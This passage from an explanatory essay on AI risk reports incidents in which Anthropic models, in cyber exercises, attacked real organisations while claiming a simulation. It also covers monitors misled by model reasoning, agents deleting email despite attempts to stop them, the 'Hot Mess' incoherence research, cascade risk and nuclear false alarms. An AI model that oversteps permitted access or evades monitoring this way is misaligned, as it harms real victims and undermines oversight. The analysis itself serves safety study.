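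The experiments replayed only parts of the runs, so some of the misconduct in the replays may have continued harmful behaviour from earlier in the record. They also relied heavily on other AI models to classify the results. Anthropic examined Mythos 5's internals for doubts it had not written down and found weak signs of them, though the tools it used can produce false readings. Anthropic found no evidence that the model knew its reasoning was dishonest.

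People had given the models the false premise. Practice networks commonly contain realistic details, so a convincing target would not by itself show that the prompt was wrong. A human contractor given the same assurance might have made the same mistake for the first hour. But these runs involved between 10 and 34 hours of active work, and Mythos 5 spent part of that time looking for a phone number and money to pay for one, which few people would expect in an exercise.

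A separate test suggests that the misconfiguration was not necessary for this behaviour. The UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for an exercise on a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs (21%). TecnoAndroid's *Claude Mythos 5 attacca GitHub durante un test di sicurezza* reports that the institute found that telling the model a real person was on the other side did not lower the rate of attacks. This is more worrying than the replays in which a flat statement stopped the model from taking the original route.

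### A small chance of a large harm

A model can sincerely think it is in a simulation and still be wrong to continue. Suppose it puts the chance that its target is real at 0.5%. Attacking a real target would do 1,000 units of harm, and finishing the exercise is worth 1 unit. (The units are invented.) The expected harm is

0.005 × 1,000 = 5,

which is five times the gain. The model should stop, even though it is 99.5% sure that nobody would get hurt. With these stakes, continuing makes sense only if the chance that the target is real is below 1 in 1,000.

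Mythos 5 gave a higher chance than that in one replay, answering 5% when researchers asked how likely its target was to be real. They reminded it that it had said it wouldn't take the step against a real target, and asked why it was going ahead. It called the 5% a "lazy hedge" and lowered it to between 1% and 2%, or less. With the stakes above, that reduces the expected harm from 50 to between 10 and 20, or less, which still doesn't justify continuing. This was typical. When the model admitted some chance of real harm and researchers asked why it was carrying on, it went back to claiming certainty in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back in 7%. On average, Opus 4.7 gave a 25% chance that the company had nothing to do with the exercise.

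The failure was therefore partly that the models gave too little weight to the stakes. Anthropic calls this recklessness and distinguishes it from biased reasoning about the evidence. Recognizing real systems better would make a model's probability estimates more accurate, but a model that ignores a 5% chance of serious harm would still cause that harm in about one in twenty such cases, even if its estimates were perfect.

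The same arithmetic shows why developers shouldn't train models to stop at any doubt. If the worst outcome were 10 units of harm, the expected harm at 0.5% would be only 0.05, and stopping would waste the exercise. Often a model can instead check whether the target is real. Suppose checking uses up 0.1 units of value and always gives the right answer. The model then finishes the exercise in the 99.5% of cases where the target is simulated, for an expected value of 0.995 − 0.1 = 0.895. In the earlier example, where the expected harm was 5, this is better than both stopping (0) and continuing without checking (1 − 5 = −4).

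The check has to be reliable, though. When researchers replayed the period in which the research model tested whether its internet was real, the model wrongly concluded in 75% of replays that it was simulated. At that error rate, the expected harm is still 0.005 × 0.75 × 1,000 = 3.75, far above the gain. Asking a person who knew how the test was set up would have been a better check than more reasoning by the same model.

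### How far the six assumptions held

The models were competent in other respects, since they worked alone for hours and got into systems that nobody had prepared for them. It is less clear that they lacked the ability to tell a real company from a simulation, because Mythos 5 read the evidence well out of context. But an operator depends on what a model does in the middle of a long task, where the error did occur and recurred in replays.

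Anthropic's audits did not reveal misalignment this severe before it released Mythos 5. It had never tested a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. It has since built a simulated one, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33%, but the older Opus 4.7 did so in 22%, so the models did not improve steadily from one to the next. The rates are hard to interpret because an automated tester was trying to provoke misconduct and the models were right that they were in a simulation.

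Later results are more encouraging. In November, Anthropic tested whether models would use resources outside their permitted environment to finish routine tasks. Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 did so at a rate of 25.8%, Mythos 5.1 at 12.7%, and Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 series at between 0.6% and 1.6%. The test environments were deliberately weak, so these rates don't represent everyday use, but they suggest that training can shrink this gap within months.

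One training decision probably made Mythos 5 worse. Anthropic had trained two versions. One practised on some tasks that developers had made impossible, and was rewarded on them only for accepting failure. The other skipped those tasks and was also penalised for asking unnecessary clarifying questions. The company chose the second version because employees found it much more usable, and because weak evidence suggested that practice on impossible tasks made models lazy. It now thinks that leaving those tasks out was a mistake. Like the Uber engineers who switched off the emergency brake, Anthropic gave up a safeguard for a smoother product, although its researchers had less reason to think the safeguard worked.

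The fourth assumption, that people entrust the system with something consequential, held only by accident. Nobody at Anthropic or Irregular decided to give a model with its safeguards off access to the internet. An inventory of the models' permissions would have listed no internet access, which under the checklist would have been evidence against the assumption. Such an inventory is useful only if someone tests its accuracy.

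Errors went uncaught for months. Nobody had checked every route to the internet before the tests, or watched the logs in real time. The filters on Anthropic's released models would have blocked the three main incidents, but the company had turned them off to measure what the models could do. Anthropic had managed to reach two of the three organisations in the July report, and neither had noticed the intrusion. In a follow-up letter, the office of US Rep. Casar complained that nothing in the company's reply to his questions suggested its own systems would have caught the incidents. The timing supports him, since the review began two days after OpenAI's disclosure.

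A monitor that reads a model's reasoning might not have helped with the worst case. Anthropic later ran one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, and the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the model's repeated statements that everything was simulated led the monitor to treat the actions as simulated too. When researchers removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about half. With the research model, however, the monitor raised the alarm only because the model had written down the harm it was doing.

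Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, and Nolan (2026) reports that it also paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. Live monitors now halt test and training runs when a model probes the boundary of its environment or unexpectedly reaches the internet. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that the company planned new rules for outside testers and moved 150 product engineers to work mainly on security. Anthropic has also expanded the training on impossible tasks.

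Nearly all the analysis of the four incidents comes from Anthropic, whose models caused them. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, agreed to investigate for an initial eight weeks, with access to transcripts and staff. It appears not to have published its findings by late November 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that METR's November study of how Anthropic uses AI in its own research is a separate project. The October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is also separate, and relied solely on a document from Anthropic.

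The last assumption requires harm from which humanity could never recover, and these incidents fell far short of that. The victims can change passwords and rebuild systems, but some of the damage is permanent because personal data can't be made private again once a stranger has read it. The legal consequences may also be serious. Ilia Kolochenko, a lawyer and the founder of the security firm ImmuniWeb, argued in SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'* that prosecutors would have to investigate if a victim filed a criminal complaint. He also argued that AI companies using such incidents for marketing were "playing with fire".

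The damage stayed small partly because the models kept to their assigned exercise. Anthropic found no sign that they coordinated with other agents, hid what they had done or pursued goals of their own. Circumstances also limited the damage. One run ended when the session timed out, another when the victim's system stopped responding, and a third when the early Opus 4.6 reached its text limit. PyPI's automatic removal of the package was the only outside safeguard known to have cut an attack short, and it didn't depend on what the model believed.

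## Erratic failures on long tasks, and whether accidents can add up

When Anthropic replayed Claude Opus 4.7's attack on a real company, the model went ahead in 69% of the replays, so its mistake was fairly consistent. Many AI agent failures are less consistent. An agent may delete a file it should have kept, then do the same job properly on a second run. Consistency matters because a misaligned system would have to pursue the wrong goal steadily, for a long time and against opposition, to take over. If capable systems mostly fail in ways that serve no goal, a takeover becomes less likely and accidents become a larger part of the danger.

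In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) tried to measure which kind of failure dominates. The research came out of an Anthropic fellowship programme and follows up a 2023 blog post in which team member Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed that more intelligent entities tend to behave less coherently, or more like a "hot mess".

### Two ways to be equally wrong

The method splits a model's error into two parts:

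error = bias² + variance.

When the answer is a number, the error is the average squared distance between the model's answers and the right one. Bias is the distance from the model's average answer to the right one, and variance is the average squared distance of its individual answers from their own average. Hägele and colleagues put the same question to one model many times and calculated

error-incoherence = variance / error.

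A score of 0 means the model makes the same mistake every time, and a score of 1 means its mistakes have no consistent direction.

Suppose a power line is carrying 100 megawatts and two models estimate the load. Each gives one of two answers, equally often. (The numbers are invented.)

| Model | Answers | Average answer | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
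| Steady | 106 or 108 | 107 | 49 | 1 | 50 | 0.02 |
| Erratic | 94 or 108 | 101 | 1 | 49 | 50 | 0.98 |

The models are equally inaccurate, but they need different fixes. An operator who knew the steady model's bias could subtract 7 from every answer and be almost exactly right. No fixed correction would help much with the erratic model, but averaging would. The mean of ten independent answers has a tenth of the variance of a single answer, so the erratic model's error would fall from 50 to 1 + 4.9 = 5.9, while the steady model's would fall only to 49.1.

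The letters A to D can't be averaged, so for multiple-choice questions Hägele and colleagues mainly used the probabilities that a model gives to each option. If the model gives the right option a probability p, the error is −ln p. To find the model's typical answer, they averaged the logarithms of each option's probability over many attempts, converted the averages back to probabilities, and rescaled them to add up to one. Bias is the error of that typical answer, and variance measures how far the individual attempts diverge from it.

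For example, a model might give the right one of two options a probability of 0.8 on one attempt and 0.2 on the next. Its average error is 0.916. Its typical answer is 50:50, which has an error of 0.693. The remaining 0.223 is variance, so the error-incoherence is 0.223/0.916, or 0.24. A model that answered 50:50 every time would have an error-incoherence of 0, and so would a model that always chose the wrong option. "Bias" in this sense covers consistent ignorance as well as consistent pursuit of a wrong goal.

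### Longer reasoning and larger models

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, all released in 2025. The models answered difficult science questions (from the GPQA benchmark), general-knowledge questions (MMLU) and questions about attitudes relevant to AI risk, such as a model's attitude to being disconnected. They also worked as agents on real software problems (SWE-bench), where the error measure was based on which automatic tests their code failed. The researchers generally collected at least 30 attempts at each question.

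They sorted the questions by how long the models reasoned about them, or by how many actions the agents took. In every setting, error-incoherence rose with length. They measured only how much the answers varied in meaning for open-ended versions of the risk questions, because these had no right answer to measure bias against. This variation also rose with length. Sonnet 4 answered one question about disconnection differently in nearly every attempt.

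Models reason for longer about harder questions, so difficulty alone could explain why longer reasoning goes with higher error-incoherence. To check, Hägele and colleagues split the attempts at each question into a longer and a shorter half. The longer attempts had clearly higher error-incoherence, although they were about as accurate. This comparison removes differences in difficulty between questions, but the result could still come from the questions themselves. A question may have one answer that a short argument can reach and several that only long arguments make plausible, in which case longer attempts would produce more varied answers whichever model made them.

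Error-incoherence rose in attempts that naturally ran long, but when the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, it fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. The fall was much smaller than the rise. Hägele and colleagues suggest that a larger budget may give a model more room to notice and correct its mistakes. An attempt that runs long on its own, by contrast, may already have gone wrong.

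A task's length alone need not make errors more erratic. Suppose every step adds a constant error of 1 and an independent random error with a variance of 9. After one step, the error-incoherence is 0.9. After 100 steps, the constant errors add up to 100, or 10,000 when squared, while the variance is only 900, so the error-incoherence falls to 0.08. If long tasks make failures more erratic, early mistakes must usually be changing what happens later, so that different attempts diverge. Hägele and colleagues did not test the mechanism.

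The results for model size are less clear. Among Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, the larger ones made fewer errors. Their errors were also more consistent on easy questions but less consistent on the hardest ones, though Hägele and colleagues call this last trend noisy. The paper also reports a survey by Sohl-Dickstein in which one group of people ranked animals, organisations, people and AI models by intelligence, and another group ranked them by coherence. The entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

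The clearest effect of size came from an artificial task. The researchers wrote a program that finds the lowest point of a mathematical valley,

f(x) = ½ (x − b)ᵀA(x − b),

by repeatedly taking a step of fixed length in the steepest downhill direction. The lowest point is at x = b, and the matrix A makes the valley 50 times more sharply curved in one direction than in another. They trained language models of various sizes to predict the program's next step, written out as digits, and then let each model find its own way down. The larger models ended up lower in the valley, but their bias had shrunk much faster than their variance. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the models learned what to aim for sooner than they learned to hold a long course towards it.

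Combining attempts reduced the variance as theory predicts. In a test with 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question, averaging the answers in groups of E, up to 32 at a time, reduced the variance in proportion to 1/E and left the bias unchanged. If 90% of a model's error is variance, averaging nine attempts brings that share down to half. But an agent that acts in the world usually can't use this remedy, because actions such as deleting a database can't be repeated and averaged.

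### The dispute over "incoherence"

RobertM argued in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* that this measure has little to do with what people normally mean by incoherence. He imagined a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Almost all of its error is variance, so it counts as extremely incoherent, but it hardly ever makes a mistake. A superintelligence that had taken over the world could get the same score. A broken program that gives the same answer to every question, however, counts as perfectly coherent.

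A commenter on the post added that the best strategy sometimes requires randomness. A perfect player of rock-paper-scissors picks each move at random a third of the time, and such a measure could treat that as noise. Another commenter pointed out that a nematode may be more coherent than a human, but an emerging civilisation of orcas would be much safer living next to the nematode. A creature's power over others depends on what it can do, and it can waste much of its effort on conflicting projects and still do harm.

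RobertM also thought the paper's abstract reported the results for model size selectively. He cited the paper's figures for another family, Gemma 3, in which error-incoherence fell as the models grew on four of the five groups of questions and rose slightly only on the hardest. Several of the other upward slopes looked to him like noise. He also objected that when a small model gets lost in the artificial valley, its bias comes from a lack of skill rather than from aiming at the wrong place, so the experiment provides almost no evidence about a highly skilled system with bad aims.

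One commenter defended the research by arguing that if a system's skills carried over to new situations better than its goals did, it would pursue the goals it had competently and so fail in the same direction each time, like the CoinRun agent. Scattered failures are some evidence against this kind of failure. RobertM answered that a system hiding its intentions would look erratic but friendly while anyone was measuring it. Even the first commenter thought the paper provides only extremely weak evidence that much more capable AI will be more prone to confusion than to scheming.

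The research team accepted part of the criticism in a reply. They said the term "coherence" had confused readers and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. They had not studied how many errors a model makes, or whether the errors within a single attempt are related, though both may matter for alignment. They also agreed that some passages had overstated what the results imply, especially for superintelligence, and promised revisions.

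In the revised texts, Hägele and colleagues often write "error incoherence" where they had written "incoherence". Their blog post now calls the results "a piece of evidence" about future failures instead of "evidence", and calls the finding about long tasks the most robust. They have narrowed their claim that the results shift alignment priorities, and now say that people should worry relatively more about reward hacking, in which a system earns its reward in a way its designers didn't intend. They have also replaced one warning that unpredictable AI is still dangerous with a paragraph on the limits of the method. The post still suggests that future failures may look more like industrial accidents, and the paper still concludes that advanced systems will probably fail in ways that don't correspond to any stable goal.

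That conclusion goes further than the experiments support. The tasks all had clear targets, and Hägele and colleagues say the results may differ when developers train a system on a badly chosen one. They divide bias into error from missing the training target and error from the target itself being wrong. Greater capability should reduce the first kind and the variance, but it doesn't reduce the second kind, which would then make up most of the remaining error. The robots that learned a faulty reward from ranked movements had this second kind of bias.

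### What an 80% success rate conceals

Average ability can look impressive long before a system is reliable. METR, the organisation that agreed to investigate Anthropic's incidents, measures the length of task that an agent can complete, in terms of how long the task would take a skilled person. For Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model evaluated in early 2026, METR put this time horizon at 16 hours or more for a success rate of 50%, but only 3 hours and 6 minutes for a success rate of 80%. (METR considers its tasks too short to measure horizons above 16 hours reliably.)

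A simple model gives an idea of what happens at higher standards. If the horizon at 50% is exactly 16 hours and the agent is equally likely to make a fatal slip in every hour of a task, its chance of finishing a task of t hours is

0.5^(t/16).

That formula gives an 80% success rate on tasks of 5.2 hours, which is already longer than METR's figure, and a 99% success rate on tasks of about 14 minutes. Few people would let an operator run a power grid if he could be trusted for only a quarter of an hour, even if he did well on two-day projects.

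Two different systems can also have the same 80% success rate. One fails at random on a fifth of its attempts at any task, while the other always succeeds on four-fifths of the tasks and always fails on the rest. If failures are obvious and easy to undo, allowing three attempts cuts the random system's failure rate to 0.2³, or 0.8%, but the other system still fails on a fifth of its tasks. If an agent gets only one attempt at a task, the two systems are equally risky beforehand. Testers can tell them apart by repeating the same tasks many times, as Hägele and colleagues did.

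Researchers rarely have such repetitions for accidents with deployed agents. In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit wiped a software company's database and then apologised for a "catastrophic failure". Hägele and colleagues cite this as an example of failures that seem random and serve no coherent goal. It may well have been one, but a single run can't show whether the agent would have done the same thing again.

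*The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* (2026) relays reports of two incidents at Meta. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.) In one, the director of alignment at Meta's Superintelligence Labs connected an agent to her real email account, and it began deleting messages. It continued despite her attempts to stop it, so she had to run to her computer and halt it manually. In the other, an internal agent posted an answer without approval, and an employee followed its inaccurate advice, which temporarily exposed sensitive data to staff who weren't authorised to see it.

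The inbox incident complicates the fifth assumption, that errors go uncaught. The owner knew more about such failures than almost anyone, and she noticed the error while it was happening, but she had no working way to stop the agent from where she was. When an agent acts quickly, catching an error in time requires being able to stop the agent as well as notice the error.

People usually notice and fix frequent errors, but erratic failures are easy to dismiss. If the agent works on a second try, the user may have little reason to report the problem, and the developer has trouble reproducing it.

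### Disasters that don't require a superintelligence

None of these accidents was close to a catastrophe. Like other repeated errors, such accidents would threaten humanity only if a single one did enormous damage or if many together weakened society's ability to recover.

*The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* argues that people have neglected the possibility that a moderately capable system could do catastrophic harm to a civilisation that responds badly. It says that most stories about AI takeover feature an extremely capable machine because their writers assume that humanity defends itself fairly well. The systems in the post are slightly better than people at the relevant science, but they can't rapidly improve themselves or outwit everybody. In one example, they slowly develop a virus with the help of human sympathisers and document some of the work in public. Some people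 object, but they have no power, and those in charge are busy or have been told that the concern is exaggerated.

In the other examples, which are just as mundane, a ministry tells a laboratory to turn off its safety filters because they hurt the country's competitiveness, a company leaves out an alignment technique that would add 2% to its costs, and officials play down the first deaths. The post supports these examples with real lapses, including an OpenAI training run in which a bug reversed the sign of the reward. Reviewers had been giving sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model learned to produce as much of it as possible. The team was asleep and discovered this only after the run had finished.

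In these scenarios the incompetence is mostly human. The machines pursue recognisably bad goals with reasonable skill, so the argument does not show that erratic machines could destroy humanity. It does challenge the inability argument, because the absence of superintelligence does not guarantee everyone's safety. The skill an attack requires depends on how good the defence is, and the defence may be poor.

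A commenter on the post objected that a disaster that kills everyone is much less likely without a superintelligence. The commenter also argued that a wide range of disasters could stop AI research without killing everyone, because the research depends on many other things working, including chip factories, laboratories and power supplies. The commenter imagined AI systems that are good at hacking but bad at writing secure code. They fill the internet with scams, viruses and worthless papers until nobody trusts a software library or a chip design. People go back to pen and paper, and large-scale AI development stops.

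Both objections are persuasive against a long chain of worsening accidents, because each accident makes the next generation of AI harder to build. They are less persuasive against a single attack with a weapon that needs no further research, such as an engineered virus. A society that has lost its computers may still be in danger, since it may also have lost much of its ability to detect an epidemic or distribute food. Whether it could recover depends on how much of that ability remains, which neither the post nor the comments estimate.

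### Losing resilience before anything breaks

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh gives a more careful account of how small harms could add up, distinguishing decisive from accumulative existential risk. Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, summarises the distinction in a commentary on AI and human survival. A decisive risk is the risk of an abrupt, large-scale event caused by agents with central control over the means, such as a deliberate nuclear war. An accumulative risk grows as many AI systems across politics, the economy and the armed forces gradually weaken the institutions that depend on them. A shock that those institutions would once have absorbed then causes them to collapse together.

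Vredenburgh's model for this is a financial crisis that no single bank intends. Over decades of deregulation, banks keep less and less cash in reserve. Nothing seems wrong because a bank that runs short can borrow from another, but once reserves fall below a certain point, the other banks have nothing to lend.

A little arithmetic shows why such a system can look healthy until late. Suppose that each organisation that fails brings down m others on average. One initial failure then leads to an expected total of

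1 + m + m² + … = 1/(1 − m)

failures, as long as m is below 1. When m is 0.5, the total is 2, and when m is 0.8, it is 5. At 0.95 it is 20, and at 1 or above the failures can spread until they run out of organisations. The first failure may be equally small in every case, perhaps one agent's bad advice. Counting accidents, or even making them rarer, doesn't reveal how close m is to 1.

AI could raise m, for example if firms dismiss the staff who could have taken over from a failed system, or connect their agents directly to one another's. If firms all use the same model, correlated errors can also make their systems fail together without one failure causing another. Vredenburgh therefore favours monitoring and testing how well the whole system would cope with a shock, as central banks now do with stress tests, in addition to checking each part. An AI stress test might involve switching off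 a widely used model for a day, in a controlled exercise, to see which services stop.

The last of the six assumptions is the difficult one. Financial crises are the leading example of accumulative collapse, but economies have recovered from them, often painfully. To be existential, the failures would also have to remove the means of recovery or leave people permanently unable to govern themselves. Vredenburgh would also count a world in which humans survive with extremely low wellbeing, perhaps because AI systems have taken most of the resources. These outcomes are conceivable, but there is much weaker evidence that society is moving towards them than that individual agents make mistakes.

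Accumulative risk is also hard to regulate one decision at a time. Suppose each of 10,000 deployments independently adds a 1 in 100,000 chance of disaster. Any one of them looks worth the risk, but together they produce a chance of about 9.5%. Vredenburgh points out that the precautionary principle, under which officials should avoid choices with a sufficient likelihood of very serious harm, leads to different decisions depending on whether they apply it to one deployment or to all of them. The principle includes no rule for choosing between the two, and she doubts that politicians will choose the wider view.

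### Whether early failures protect us

If small accidents prompt people to fix their causes, preventing those accidents could be a mistake. In *AI Safety* (2024), Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue for an extreme version of this idea, that safety measures may make an eventual catastrophe worse. They describe a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. If she gets it, she will climb higher before she falls and will die instead of breaking a few bones, so it would be wrong to give her any.

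For AI, the argument has four premises:

1. A serious safety failure will certainly happen. (Cappelen and colleagues suggest counting any event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.)
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. We should expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if we adopt safety measures than if we don't.
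4. If we expect an action to make things worse, we shouldn't do it.

It follows that we should not adopt the measures. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle, in which seemingly sound reasoning leads to a highly implausible conclusion, and they challenge supporters of AI safety to say which premise is false. They exempt ordinary precautions, such as sterilising surgical instruments, because these don't help the instruments become more dangerous.

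A small calculation helps to locate the problem. Say an early failure does 1 unit of harm and a late one does L units, and that the safety measure reliably prevents the early failure. Let p be the probability that the measure also prevents the late failure, and let q be the probability that an early failure would have prevented it, for instance by frightening governments into a ban. The expected harm is (1 − p)L with the measure and 1 + (1 − q)L without it. The measure is therefore better whenever

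p > q − 1/L.

When L is large, the last term hardly matters, and the measure is worth having if it is at least as likely to prevent the late disaster as an early disaster would be. In the climber's case, p is 0 because the chalk can't prevent her fall, and q is 1 because a climber with broken bones can't carry on. AI differs in both respects. An accident at one company leaves its competitors free to continue, so it may harm its victims without protecting anyone else.

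Cappelen and colleagues consider several replies. The one they call optimism holds that safety can improve faster than the danger grows, which amounts to saying that p can be high. They doubt this because every safeguard depends on fallible people and devices, and because near-perfect safety takes great precision while destruction takes none. Even if protective and harmful abilities grew at the same rate, they would sometimes fall out of balance, and later imbalances would do more damage. These are good reasons to think that p is below 1. But the calculation only requires p to be comparable to q, and learning the right lesson from an early disaster would depend on the same fallible people.

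Cappelen and colleagues group other replies under holism, because these replies look beyond the first failure. People might learn more from a serious accident than from a trivial one, or the benefits of AI might outweigh even a final disaster. Cappelen and colleagues answer that if safety measures make one climb worse, they make every climb worse, and that nobody can be confident about whether the benefits outweigh the disaster. They concede more to an example in which a terrorist plans to destroy a village, a town and a city, and we can save only the village. If we save it, the first attack is larger because it falls on the town, but we should obviously still save it. They respond that with AI we can't be certain that the later disasters will happen anyway, or that preventing the early ones won't affect them. For example, AI that seems safe may attract more investment, which would bring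 the final disaster closer.

Mitigation means making failures less harmful, which reduces L in the calculation. Cappelen and colleagues accept that this often helps, and mention handles fixed to the rock face, which make a fall less likely and also give a falling climber something to grab. But they worry about measures that make the timing of failure less predictable. If harm grows with the square of the number of years, a failure in year 5 does 25 units of harm. A failure equally likely in year 2 or year 8 also comes in year 5 on average, but its expected harm is (4 + 64)/2 = 34 units.

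The argument also assumes that the longer a failure is delayed, the more harm it does. A disaster can't kill more people than are alive, though Cappelen and colleagues note that an AI could conceivably do something worse than kill everyone. If extinction is the worst outcome, then once AI can cause it, delaying a failure no longer adds to the harm, and the delay gives people more years to live and to look for a remedy.

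There is little evidence about how much an early disaster would change. Anthropic stopped its cyber evaluations after its models attacked real companies, but it resumed testing once it had improved its monitoring, so this minor accident didn't stop development. A disaster that killed thousands of people might have a much larger effect. In a separate article, Cappelen, Hawthorne and Goldstein judge that an accident is more likely than careful reflection to lead to a ban on powerful AI.

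Vredenburgh agrees with them about decisive risk but finds the idea less convincing for accumulative risk, because a weakening system may produce no alarming accident until it is too late. She also argues that it would be wrong for a regulator to leave safety rules loose in the hope that an accident would build support for a ban, because this would use the accident's victims as a mere means to protect others. Regulators who refuse to do this would have to rely on luck, since the accident would need to be severe enough to bring about a ban but not severe enough to threaten humanity.

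## Machine errors in nuclear warning and crisis decisions

Nuclear weapons could lead to catastrophe more directly than a build-up of small accidents. A system that helps to warn of an attack, or to decide how to answer one, can contribute to catastrophe without being powerful itself, because the missiles are destructive enough. If it reports an attack that isn't happening and the people in charge believe the report, they may start a nuclear war.

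Computers have produced such reports several times. Those computers ran ordinary software, not machine learning, so these cases are poor evidence of how often an AI would err. They are better evidence about the fifth assumption, that errors go uncaught, because someone caught the error each time.

### Two false alarms

On the morning of 9 November 1979, computers at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, reported a massive Soviet strike. The same attack appeared on screens at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the American bombers and land-based missiles. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents with commentary, ten fighters took off, and the president's airborne command post took off without him aboard. According to a separate National Security Archive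 posting, the screens showed 1,400 missiles. Forden's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* adds that crews in the underground launch centres for Minuteman missiles received a preliminary warning.

Software that NORAD was using to test its new computers simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulation somehow reached the live display. Newspapers reported that somebody had loaded a training tape by mistake, and the event is still called the "training-tape incident", but the National Security Archive calls this a distortion. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure. His staff had earlier asked for a separate test computer, but their superiors had refused for lack of money. After the alarm, the Air Force found $16 million for a separate test centre, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by GAO, the auditors of the US Congress. The mistake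 was the reverse of the one Claude Mythos 5 made when it took the real internet for a copy.

The American warning system used satellites to detect the heat of rocket motors and radars to track the missiles themselves. Officers discovered the error by looking at the raw satellite data and checking with the radar sites. They found no sign of an attack in either and cancelled the alert within minutes. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* notes that fairly calm relations with Moscow helped, because they made officers sceptical from the start.

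A famous story about the 1979 false alarm may actually describe another one, on 3 June 1980. Robert Gates, later the US defence secretary, wrote that an aide woke President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from calling the president when the aide rang again to say it was a false alarm. Forden puts the 1979 alarm shortly before 9 a.m., so the hour fits better with the 1980 alarm, which began at about 2:26 a.m. in Washington, according to *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two US senators. NORAD was constantly sending test messages that gave the number of attacking missiles as zero, and a faulty chip replaced some of the zeros with twos. Bomber crews started their engines. Officers soon rejected the warning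 because the sensors showed no missiles, the numbers followed no plausible pattern, and different command posts were receiving conflicting reports of the attack.

Shortly after midnight, Moscow time, on 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's new satellite warning system reported the launch of an American missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in command of the bunker that monitored the satellites. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, describe the period as one of high tension, when the United States was openly planning to deploy new nuclear missiles in Europe.

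Sunlight caused the false alarm. Soviet engineers had tried to prevent such errors by pointing the satellites at the edge of the Earth, where a rising missile would stand out against black space and light from clouds would have to pass through a lot of air. That night the sun, a satellite and the American missile fields lined up so that high clouds reflected as much light as possible towards the satellite. Forden thinks this may have been the first such alignment since the system began operating the year before. If so, it was a case of distribution shift, in which a detector operates in conditions its designers never tested.

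Petrov judged the alarm false and refused to pass it on. He later explained that nobody starts a nuclear war with five missiles. According to Physics Today's *nuclear false alarm*, he also distrusted the new satellites, and the ground radars, which would have picked up real missiles minutes later, showed nothing unusual. His doubts about a warning of so few missiles were well founded. Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, concludes that the system could probably detect a massive attack but was not reliable at detecting individual launches.

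The check in 1983 was therefore less robust than the one in 1979. If the clouds had caused hundreds of false launch detections instead of five, Petrov's main argument would have been a reason to believe the alarm, and Forden thinks the Soviet Union might then have fired. But the decision to fire was not Petrov's, and his superiors might also have hesitated to start a war based on a warning from an untried system.

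Petrov used his knowledge of how a country would begin a nuclear war, which wasn't in the satellite's data. A program trained only to recognise launches would lack that knowledge. A language model trained on writing about nuclear strategy might well have it, but the Claude incidents showed that a model can have relevant knowledge and fail to use it.

### What an alarm is worth

Even a very accurate warning system produces mostly false alarms if attacks are rare enough. Suppose the chance of an attack on any given day is one in a million, the system detects 99% of attacks, and on a day without an attack it gives a false alarm with a probability of one in ten thousand. (All three numbers are invented.) By Bayes' rule,

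P(attack | alarm) = (0.000001 × 0.99) / (0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.999999 × 0.0001) ≈ 0.0098,

or about 1%. In a million days we would expect one attack and a hundred false alarms. Anyone who reads "99% detection" as "99% sure" overestimates the danger a hundredfold.

The next table changes one thing at a time. The second system in it has the same detection and false-alarm rates as the first.

| Situation | Chance that an attack is under way |
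|---|---|
| One alarm on an ordinary day | 1% |
| The same, with perfect detection | 1% |
| A second, independent system also gives an alarm | 99% |
| A second system gives an alarm, but it shares a tenth of the first one's false alarms | 9% |
| A second, independent system sees nothing | 0.01% |
| One alarm in a crisis, when the chance of attack that day is 1 in 1,000 | 91% |

Adding an independent second warning system helps enormously, while better detection makes almost no difference. Most of that benefit disappears if even a tenth of the errors are correlated. The two systems' warnings must also stay independent all the way from the sensors to the decision-maker. In 1979 the satellites and radars were working properly, but a single computer fault caused three command posts to display the same false attack.

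The last row shows why a false alarm is more dangerous in a crisis. The alarm is the same, but people have good reason to believe it. They may also overestimate the chance of an attack because they are frightened or badly informed, and then a false alarm will look like confirmation. Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studied the American alarms, argued that officers might have launched bombers, or worse, if the false warnings had coincided with serious tension or Soviet missile tests.

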